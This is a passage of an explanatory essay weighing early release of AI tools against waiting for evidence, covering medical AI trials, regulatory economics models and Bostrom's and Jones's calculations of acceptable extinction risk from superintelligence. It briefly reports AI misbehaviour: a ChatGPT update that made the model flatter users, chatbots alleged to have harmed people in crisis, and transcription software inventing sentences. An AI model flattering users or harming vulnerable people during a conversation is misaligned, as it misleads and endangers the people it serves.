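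Some evidence suggests that people keep using AI systems after early failures. More than 100 organisations were still running Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Roughly one in six American adults asks a chatbot for medical advice at least once a month, according to a survey Straight Arrow News reported several months after the Raine lawsuit. Waymo kept growing after Cruise's crash.

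Failures may cause longer delays when they lead to new laws. Thalidomide led to the stricter US drug law of 1962, which may partly explain why fewer new drugs appeared afterwards. The states' lawsuits could eventually lead to strict rules for chatbots too. But Goodman and Morgan report that the FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026, so that many AI tools that suggest diagnoses could reach clinics without its review.

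On this evidence, a single failure doesn't usually stop people from using a technology, though a disaster on the scale of thalidomide might. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly hospitals adopt new AI tools after nearby and distant failures.

### Tools that hospitals keep, and services they might lose

Hospitals can be slow to give up a weak product. In the early 2000s, hundreds of American hospitals bought software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Some charged patients extra for it, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, helped pay. The software was already widespread when studies found that it increased false alarms without detecting more cancers, Straight Arrow News reports.

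The sepsis model shows how long an old version can stay in use. Epic released its replacement in 2022. Three years later, 95 organisations had switched, but more were still using the original. Switching takes work because staff have to adjust the new version to local records and choose a new threshold for alerts. At the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100.

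Weak evidence at release makes it harder to know which products to remove later. Halamka and Cerrato cite an analysis of almost 700 FDA-cleared AI devices, which found that only six had data from randomised trials and only three reported patient outcomes. Trials are also harder to run once a tool is in routine use, because doctors may be unwilling to withhold it from half of their patients.

But hospitals that measure what a tool does can remove it if it doesn't help. Zhou's own unit at Stanford University tried an AI tool for colonoscopy for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with the tool and 41.8% without it, so the unit did not keep it.

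The harm would be more serious if AI replaced a human service that was hard to restore. Suppose a country uses AI to read mammograms and trains half as many radiologists. If the software fails ten years later, the country can switch it off in a day but will need years to train more radiologists. It is hard to find good evidence that this has happened in medicine. Most of the tools in the trials worked alongside clinicians, and even in Sweden radiologists still read every scan. The danger is plausible, but for now it is more a reason to keep training people than to count large losses.

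Supporters of early release could add that people also get stuck without a product. A village that has never had a doctor may go another twenty years without one. A mediocre AI assistant that stays in use too long does less harm there than in a hospital that could have bought a better one.

### What incident reports can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI going wrong. According to research cited by Halamka and Cerrato, one public database, the AIAAIC Repository, had more than 1,900 incidents dating back to 2008, including over 100 in health care. Among them were transcription software that invented whole sentences and an algorithm that delayed kidney transplants by overestimating how well patients' kidneys worked.

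ECRI, an independent American patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first in its list of health technology hazards for 2026. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI ranks the hazards it considers most urgent, which aren't necessarily those that cause the most frequent or severe incidents.

Regulators' recall records can show that a company withdrew or corrected a faulty medical device, but they don't cover general chatbots. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* points out that regulators don't treat these chatbots as medical devices. If one gives the man with the cough bad advice, the error won't appear in the recall records.

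A single well-documented report of this kind shows that a fault exists, and several similar ones help researchers decide where to look. But a list of reports can't show how often a fault occurs unless somebody also counts the users. Suppose chatbot A has 500 reports of harm and 50 million users, while chatbot B has 50 reports and 1 million users. A has ten times as many reports, but only 10 per million users, compared with B's 50. Even those rates would mislead if B's users were sicker, or if reporters had paid more attention to A.

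The rate of harm from an AI system then has to be compared with the rate without it. Sánchez cites estimates that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million American adults a year in clinics and doctors' offices, and that 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because of a wrong or missed diagnosis. If an AI tool prevented 1% of those deaths and disabilities but caused 2,000 others, 5,950 fewer people would die or become disabled each year. An incident database would include some of the 2,000 cases the tool caused but none of the 7,950 it prevented. But a high human error rate doesn't show that any particular tool reduces it. For example, the sepsis model was meant to catch cases that doctors missed, but it missed most sepsis cases.

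### When does it make sense to release a tool and fix it later?

People who favour early release argue that some faults appear only in real use, that companies can correct software quickly, and that people denied a new tool often use something worse. Tech Justice Law, which represents several families suing OpenAI, attacks this approach, which it describes as releasing powerful products and "learning from what happens".

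Whether the approach saves lives depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose a medical assistant would save 25 lives a month, but a fault in it would kill 15 people a month. Three more months of testing would find the fault before release, but 75 people the assistant would have saved in that time would die. If the company releases it immediately and fixes the fault after three months, the fault kills 45 people, so early release saves 30 more lives than waiting. If the repair takes more than five months, waiting saves more. If it takes four years, as it did at Epic, the fault kills 720 people.

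The argument therefore works best when the same fault affects many users and the company can detect it and get the fix to everyone. OpenAI could do both with the update that made its model flatter users. Epic's customers could not tell from the alerts alone how many cases the model had missed, and outside researchers had to work it out. Detecting a fault also does not guarantee a fix, as Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses shows.

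The case for releasing early and fixing problems later is weaker when the harm falls directly on vulnerable users. An update may protect the next teenager, but it can't help one who has already died. Companies could also have predicted, without data from millions of conversations, that some children in distress would confide in a chatbot, and tested for that before release. The case is stronger for an adult who cannot get a therapist and would otherwise have nobody to talk to.

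Real use is probably the only way to find out how much skill doctors lose by relying on an AI tool, because the loss takes months to appear. That favours a limited release in which hospitals keep measuring how well doctors work without the tool, since a software update can't restore skills they have lost.

A prompt and honest correction may also limit any loss of trust, though there is little evidence either way. The argument is weakest when an imperfect system has become entrenched, because a better version helps only the hospitals that install it.

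The point about worse alternatives applies to people like the man with the cough, but not to patients in the hospitals that used Epic's model, who already had doctors and nurses watching over them. Those patients would have lost little if Epic had spent another year testing it.

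## When is it better to wait for more evidence?

Waiting for more evidence is useful only when acting now would be hard to undo and people expect to learn something that could change their minds. Economists call the benefit of postponing such a choice the option value of waiting. Another year of testing would have been worthwhile for Epic's sepsis model because it would probably have exposed the fault, and because hospitals were slow to replace the model once they had it.

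The idea comes from decisions about nature. A government that keeps an old forest can still let farmers clear it later, but clearing it can't be undone. If biologists may soon find out whether the plants contain useful medicines, the government has a reason to keep the forest until they do. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that waiting gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

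### A worked example

Suppose a health ministry is considering an AI medical assistant that would be useful for 60 months. The ministry thinks there is a 10% chance the assistant is harmful, perhaps because it persuades sick people to stay at home. Each month, a good assistant would do 1 unit of good and a harmful one would do 3 units of harm. Twelve months of evidence would show which it is.

| What the ministry does | Total if good (90%) | Total if harmful (10%) | Expected total |
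|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a 12-month trial | 48 | 0 | 43.2 |
| Releases it and can never withdraw it | 60 | −180 | 36 |
| Releases it and can withdraw it after 12 months | 60 | −36 | 50.4 |

If the ministry could never withdraw the assistant, waiting would be better by 7.2 units, which is the option value. Waiting gives up a year of use, worth 7.2 units on average (12 × 0.6), but avoids a 10% chance of 48 more months of harm, an expected loss of 14.4 units. Releasing the assistant at once would be best if the ministry could withdraw it, because patients would get the first year's benefits and any harm would stop as soon as the evidence came in.

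The total of 50.4 depends on the ministry learning as much from ordinary use as it would from a trial. If nobody noticed the harm, the power to withdraw the assistant would not help, and the total would fall back to 36. Release is still better than the trial if the ministry finds the harm and acts within 36 months. If the ministry finds the harm after 12 months, release is better even with only a 60% chance of getting clinics to stop using the assistant, but waiting is better if that chance is below 50%.

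The choice also depends on whether the ministry can withdraw the assistant and how long the trial takes. If the ministry can withdraw it, the trial is better once the chance of harm exceeds 25%, because the first year of use would then do more harm than good on average. If it cannot, the trial is better from about 6% upwards, but a trial longer than 20 months would not be worth the wait.

Waiting can also do permanent harm, which the 43.2 already allows for. The OECD chapter similarly argues that governments waiting for better climate science may avoid wasting money but let the planet warm in the meantime.

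### Forty years to adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove dangerous. In their model, many industries can each keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, and if it does, some of the industries using it will be unable to switch back. Each year without such harm makes people more confident that it won't come.

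In this model, an industry should switch when

gain from using the technology now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck with it

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the danger would appear if it exists, and η is the chance that an industry could not switch back. If every industry could switch back, η would be zero, and each industry should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Going slowly is therefore justified only if the damage is partly irreversible.

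Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a new technology that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the danger takes 20 years on average to appear, and an industry that has adopted the technology has a 50% chance of being stuck with it. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every industry. Adoption is this slow because people learn slowly about the danger, and 20 years without any sign of it would lower its probability only from 20% to about 8%.

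If the technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because, in the model, more capable AI does more damage when people misuse it. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and they assume that the harm in each industry would be at least as large as the benefit. When the harm is smaller than the benefit, Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-improving technology should spread faster, though still gradually. Their timetable also suits homework tutors poorly, because an education ministry that can test a tutor in a term has no reason to wait decades. Their most widely applicable result is that a company that bears only part of the damage will adopt AI too soon, even if it judges the danger correctly.

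### What if people learn only by using it?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few use the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning" and shows that much depends on this assumption. In his 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, he assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

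Under this assumption, the ministry in the worked example learns nothing by waiting. After 12 months it would face the same 10% risk with only 48 months left, worth 28.8 units, so waiting becomes the worst choice. If the ministry could withdraw the assistant after release, it should release it even at a 50% chance of harm. It would lose 12 units on average in the first year, but the 50% chance of 48 good months afterwards would be worth 24 units on average. The highest chance of harm the ministry should accept is 25% if it can learn nothing from use, rising to 62.5% if it learns from use and can act on what it learns.

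If the ministry cannot withdraw the assistant, a partial release may be best. Suppose the chance of discovering the harm in the first year equals the share of patients who use the assistant. Releasing it to everyone would be certain to reveal the harm, but the ministry could not then withdraw it from anyone. The best choice is to give it to 75% of patients at first, though this raises the expected total only slightly, from 36 units for a full release to 36.9.

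Gans compares each case with what a government would do if it could learn nothing. An optimistic government is one that already expects more good than harm.

| | Release can be undone | Release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals the harm | Release more | Release less if optimistic, sometimes more if pessimistic |
| Time or laboratory work reveals the harm | No change | Release less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

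Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimistic government should hold back when it cannot undo a release. They disagree because they make different assumptions about whether people can learn about the harm without using the technology. Whether they can depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives instructions for a cyberattack, but they cannot find out whether an AI tutor makes pupils lazy unless some pupils use it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may teach people things their model leaves out.

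Environmental economists had the same argument decades earlier. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) noted that an oil company has to drill off the Californian coast to find out what is there, while biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing the trees. They thought the forest was usually the better comparison. They added that much depends on how much drilling is needed, since a few exploratory wells may be enough.

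A trial of an AI system is itself a small amount of use. The model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) includes the smallest number of users needed to reveal a harm for certain. If a thousand patients are enough, a health ministry can run a trial of a medical assistant and keep it from everyone else until the result is known. If the harm appears only when a whole country uses the assistant, no trial can find it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend that the regulator first decide whether a system needs a limited test, then use the results to allow a wider release or order its withdrawal.

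### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also at MIT, allow for learning from both time and use. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considered only learning from use. In the newer paper, the regulator may know less about the technology than the company does. The company may also gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from harm.

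One proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator caps how far a company may expand by each date and adjusts the cap as she learns more. The company may do as it likes below the cap. For example, she might let a medical chatbot serve 10,000 patients by March, and 100,000 by June if follow-up calls find no rise in missed emergencies.

The regulator should set the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself, given what she knows. If the company expands right up to the cap, the result is the same as if she had been in charge. If it stops short, it has probably learned something bad or is waiting to learn more. Since the company worries less about harm than society does, a danger that slows even the company is a good reason for society to slow down too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator does at least as well on average under this policy as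 she would by running the technology herself, whatever the company knows. No other policy can guarantee her more. Among policies with this guarantee, it is the only one she would never later want to replace, so she doesn't have to commit to it in advance.

The proof fails if the company is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, since a speed limit cannot make it release a useful tool. The theory also leaves open how high the limit should be and who should set it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote that a few months before Amodei described cyberattacks by AI agents in his essay.

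### When a new version arrives before the results

The worked example assumes that what the ministry learns in the first year stays true for the next four, but AI products often change much faster than that. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 publications on language models in medicine, including only 84 randomised trials. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old when the results appeared. For preprints, which researchers post before other scientists review them, the median was three months.

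By the time Agweyu and colleagues published the results of the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, OpenAI had removed the model behind the tool, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, though software developers could still use it (OpenAI (2026)). Newer models can be retired even sooner after release. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT the following March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

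Early replacement can reverse the case for waiting. Suppose the maker replaces the ministry's assistant after 24 months instead of 60, and the trial provides no evidence about its successor. Waiting for the trial then yields 10.8 units (12 × 0.9), while releasing the assistant immediately, even irreversibly, yields 14.4 (24 × 0.6). In this example, a 12-month trial is worth waiting for only if the result stays useful for at least two years after it arrives.

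Slow trials are only part of the problem. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the randomised trials tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study, though there were only 22 of them. Researchers could therefore do better by choosing the newest model when they register a trial, or by designing the trial so they can replace the model partway through.

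A trial in which the model can be replaced tests the whole service, including how the clinic uses the advice and who checks it. But it gives weaker evidence about any one version, and a new version can bring a new fault, as when an update made ChatGPT too flattering. Each replacement would still need a quick check before patients used it.

### Three tools, three answers

A school can cancel a homework tutor in a day, and a pupil who has learned too little in one term can catch up in the next. The habit of using AI is harder to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove ChatGPT from secondary schools, even if it turns out to harm learning. This applies more to a chatbot on a pupil's own phone than to a tutor the school pays for.

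Trials of tutors are also quick. The Turkish experiment took only four lessons and a test to show that unrestricted GPT-4 left pupils worse off. But a trial in a few classes would miss what happens when every pupil has a tutor. Gans points out that AI could reduce pupils' motivation by making their work harder to assess, but could also give them new ways to learn in the longer term. A ministry should probably wait a term for a trial, then expand access to the tutor in stages and keep testing pupils without it.

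A ministry that is waiting for more evidence can gather some of it by running a pilot in its own schools. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, treats a pilot as a third choice besides adopting and waiting, because an organisation that only waits learns nothing about its own use of a tool. A ministry can read about a trial in Sierra Leone, but it has to try the tutor itself to find out whether its teachers can build lessons around it.

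The case for early release is stronger for a tool that checks a doctor's notes, because the clinic can switch it off and the doctor still makes every decision. A wrong prescription may do permanent harm, but the Kenyan trial found no serious harm that reviewers linked to AI Consult. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Enrolling enough patients to do so would have taken well over two years at the same rate, and the researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial.

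By the end of such a trial, the clinics would probably be using a different model. It makes more sense to release the tool to some clinicians, compare their patients with those of other clinicians, and add clinics until the numbers are large enough. The clinics should also keep checking whether clinicians are losing skills.

A chatbot for people in crisis is the most difficult of the three. A death is irreversible, and withdrawing the chatbot can also hurt people who depend on it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, some users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* notes that some people had used it as their main source of comfort. OpenAI eventually retired it from ChatGPT, so the release could be undone, but the process was slow and painful for some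 users.

Suicide, the outcome that matters most, is also too rare for an ordinary trial. If 10 people in 100,000 would die by suicide in a year, researchers would need about 7 million participants for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8. Recruiting only people at very high risk, of whom one in 100 would die by suicide within a year, would cut this to about 70,000. A smaller trial could measure distress, or whether people contacted a human counsellor, in a few weeks, but it could easily miss harm that builds up over months of conversation, the kind the Raine family alleges.

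For these reasons a company should test a crisis chatbot before offering it to everyone. It could start with a small trial in which counsellors follow the conversations and can step in, and compare the chatbot with an existing helpline. But people in crisis already confide in general chatbots that nobody has tested for this purpose. If the small trial showed that a specialised chatbot was safer than these, holding it back for a perfect trial could leave people with something worse.

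### Users as research subjects

In the Kenyan trial, research assistants explained the study to patients and asked for their written consent, and 322 people declined. People who use a newly released chatbot also help to test its safety, usually without knowing it. Nobody is required to phone them two weeks later to check how they are, and the company doesn't have to share what it learns. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in an interview, quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, that the only way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn".

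AI developers learn from their users' accidents, as makers of cars and kitchen knives do, and asking millions of people to sign a form before every software update would slow down repairs. But consent matters more as the possible harm grows, and a child or a person in crisis may be unable to judge the risk. Some of the harm also falls on people who never chose to use the product, such as victims of fraud committed with AI.

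A randomised rollout gives people access while producing good evidence. The provider draws lots to decide who gets the tool first, follows everyone in the same way, and then extends or withdraws it. The 19-university trial worked this way, with some classes waiting a term for their tools. When Penda first tested AI Consult, it similarly chose at random which clinicians would have the tool during their normal work, and Kenya's health ministry and an ethics committee approved the study, as Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* reports.

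In the worked example, giving the assistant to a random half of patients in the first year yields 46.8 units if the ministry can withdraw it, compared with 43.2 from keeping it from everyone during a trial. Releasing it to everyone yields 50.4 if the ministry can spot the harm without a comparison group, but only 36 if it cannot.

If the tool works, people who lose the lottery are worse off for not having it. Korom and colleagues estimated that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year across Penda's clinics, so keeping it from half of the clinicians for a year would leave about 11,000 visits with errors it would have prevented. A provider that could easily give a tool to everyone should therefore decide before the comparison starts what would count as a clear answer, and end the comparison as soon as it has one. A lottery also cannot measure harms that spread to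 people without the tool, such as disinformation.

The objection is much weaker when there isn't enough of the tool to go round. If a ministry can afford tablets for 500 of its 1,000 schools this year, half have to wait whatever it does. A lottery gives every school the same chance, and by the end of the year the ministry will know whether to buy tablets for the other 500.

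## How much risk of catastrophe would the forgone benefits justify?

A health ministry can withdraw a faulty medical assistant, but if an AI killed everyone, no one would be left to correct the mistake. The debate over how much risk of extinction is worth taking is mostly about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Nick Bostrom gave very different answers in 2003 and 2026 because he counted different people's interests each time.

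### A small slice of a very long future

In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that advanced technology could one day support an enormous number of happy people across space. Each year of delay prevents some of those lives, so the loss from delay is extremely large. Yet he thought that a utilitarian, who wants to maximize total happiness, should care much more about safety than speed.

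A delay would lose only part of the future that extinction would destroy. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting ten years late would lose one part in 100 million of that time. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 1% of it on average, or 10 million years. On these numbers, a utilitarian should accept any delay shorter than 10 million years in return for that reduction in risk.

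This reasoning takes the impersonal view, which counts the welfare of all possible future people, including those who will exist only if humanity survives. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. It therefore leaves out the vast populations of the distant future, and a ten-year delay is no longer trivial because many of the people it does count will die during it. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that person-affecting utilitarians should accept a modified version of his conclusion, but he reached a very different result when he worked through their view in detail in 2026.

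### Where the 97% comes from

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives the average person another 40 years. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

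(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is lower if the benefit is smaller. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, raising the average from 40 to 60, x would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, they would count as 120, and the threshold would be 67%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk. The calculation shows only which option gives the longer average life, and it leaves out the possibility of waiting until the launch is safer.

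### How long would it be worth waiting?

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by 5% of its value each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 47.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. In Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die in an average year, but each of them would have had a 50% chance of dying in the launch anyway, so waiting loses only about 1.25 points and is the better choice. Once the risk is down to 20%, another year gains one point and loses two. The gain and the loss are equal at a risk of about 32%, which is the best time to launch in this model.

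In general, Bostrom's formula says to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after it (0.07%), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. The formula gives these waits.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
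| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, and the longest waits come in between. Waiting through very slow progress costs lives and barely reduces the risk, while very fast progress soon leaves little to gain from waiting longer. The exception is a risk that starts above 97% and never falls, in which case the model's best option is never to launch.

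The waits are probably too short because Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. The actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people are young enough to have decades left, and the model has many of them dying too early. With a death rate of 0.8%, the risk at which to launch in the example with 5% progress would be about 12% instead of 32%. That threshold would rise as the people now alive grew older, but the wait would still be much longer than nine years.

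### Discounting, better lives and a last-minute pause

Bostrom also considers discounting future years of life by 3% a year. In the example with a 50% risk and 5% progress, this lengthens the wait from 8.8 years to about 15, because it reduces the value of distant centuries but not the danger of dying soon. Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because impatient people want that better life sooner. If life would be twice as good, the same discount shortens the wait from about 8.5 years to just under 6.

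Each extra year may also be worth less the more years a person already has. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics that the value of a lifespan grows with its length to the power 0.74. Doubling a lifespan then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person should want at least a 60% chance of heads. Applied to the choice between launching now and never, this lowers the threshold from 97% to 93%. The change is small, and the calculation assumes that a pattern found in people's choices about ordinary lifespans also holds for lives of many centuries.

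A more important change is to let the speed of safety research vary. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have built the system but before they release it, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. Suppose the risk is 40% when the system is ready, and researchers halve it in six months, cut it by another fifth over the next year, and then reduce it by only 5% a year. The best time to launch is after 18 months, when the risk is 16%. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because in many of his scenarios it is best to reach this stage sooner than planned, to benefit from the fast research, and then wait before release.

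That advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed, and on the finished system staying harmless while people study it. It also requires a developer with enough of a lead to pause. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so a company that paused alone could soon lose its lead. In a version of his model with safety tests, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails. This does better than any launch date fixed in advance. But the tests he assumes are much better at spotting a terrible system than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one.

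Ordinary medicine could also change the timing. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that treatments would slow ageing by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years.

The best date also differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 5% a year, someone with eight years left to live does best if the launch happens when the risk is 71%, and someone with 70 years left does best if it happens at 21%. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose. Many philosophers favour giving extra weight to whoever is worst off, and Bostrom finds that this usually brings the best date forward. An opposing view is that people who reach about 70 have had a full life, so the young should come first, which would make the wait significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old people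 value extra years less only when they expect to spend them in poor health.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about money. In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. He says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

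Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and since AI adds 10% to consumption, it is worth that risk. As people get richer, though, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. AI stops being worth the risk when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then offsets the 10% gain.

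How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody who consumes twice as much. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, an eighth.

With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a 4% total risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the start, and they should not use the AI at all.

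Jones also models a case where the risk occurs only once, at launch, and AI may lengthen lives as well. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption, death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

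With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. But halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, justifies a risk of more than one in four. That limit doesn't apply to longer lives, and Jones points out that they are measured in the same units as the risk.

Jones then gives more weight to the future. With γ at 3 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, as Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* would suggest. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 27% to 91%, which seems to contradict Bostrom's argument. This happens because Jones compares using AI with never using it, and denying longer lives to every future generation is a far greater loss than postponing them by a decade, the choice Bostrom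 considered.

### What today's tools would justify

Almost all of the benefit in these models comes from ending ageing and disease, except in Jones's case with γ near 1, where wealth alone can justify a large risk. Trials of today's tutors and medical assistants therefore neither support nor refute the models. For example, how much AI Consult helps patients in Nairobi doesn't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

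The same formulas give far lower thresholds for benefits like those in the trials. If medical assistants added a month to the average person's remaining 40 years, which would be a major achievement, the gain would justify a 0.2% risk of extinction under Bostrom's first calculation. The gain in the Tennessee tutoring trial would be worth about 0.9% of lifetime earnings. If everyone's consumption rose by that much, the gain would justify a risk of about 0.15% under Jones's method, using his estimate that a year of life is worth six years' consumption.

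The man with the cough doesn't need a superintelligence, because antibiotics already cure tuberculosis. His case supports putting an AI medical assistant in his health post, but it does little to justify risking everyone's life to build a superintelligence.

### What if the benefits never come, or go to a few?

Bostrom assumes, without arguing for it, that a superintelligence would provide the 1,400 years. His defenders can reply that the gain is so large that even a small chance of it matters. If a successful launch had only a 1% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, and people otherwise lived 40 years as before, life expectancy after the launch would be 53.6 years and the threshold would still be 25%. It would be 11% if the value of extra years diminished as in Bostrom's estimate.

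But this reply also shows that the result depends little on evidence. If Bostrom had assumed lives of 14,000 years, a 1% chance of them would justify a 78% risk, and no experiment favours one assumed lifespan over the other. The result also depends on what would happen without a launch now. If people now alive had an even chance of getting the same treatments anyway, from ordinary research or a later and safer AI, they could expect 720 years without a launch now, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%.

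The treatments might also reach only some of the survivors. If one person in ten got them, average life expectancy would still be 176 years, so a 77% risk would be acceptable under the model, even though the other nine would have risked their lives without benefiting.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would call the first launch mass murder, and it is hard to see why the second is better, since it would usually leave no survivors. When a reader raised this online, Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out fairness between people, and that setting out to kill a random part of humanity may differ morally from letting technology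 advance. Both points are reasonable, but they are also reasons not to let average life expectancy settle the question. Jones acknowledges the same weakness in his model, which treats the death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction.

### Children, future generations and consent

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that hardly anyone wants what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question absurd.

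Bostrom discusses people's concern for one another. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today, while he also cares about future generations. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts future people, for later work, but Häggström still considers it reckless to publish the case for haste first, when politicians might act on it.

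In the model, even a modest concern for future generations justifies a longer delay. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching after 8.8 years gives people a life expectancy of 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient chooses risky surgery for himself, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

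Supporters of an early launch can answer that dying people haven't consented to a delay either. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats waiting as neutral, but it doesn't make the two choices morally equal if killing people is worse than failing to save them. The objection about consent is also strongest against a small group that acts without asking, such as a company that launched a superintelligence tomorrow.

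### What if AI replaces humanity?

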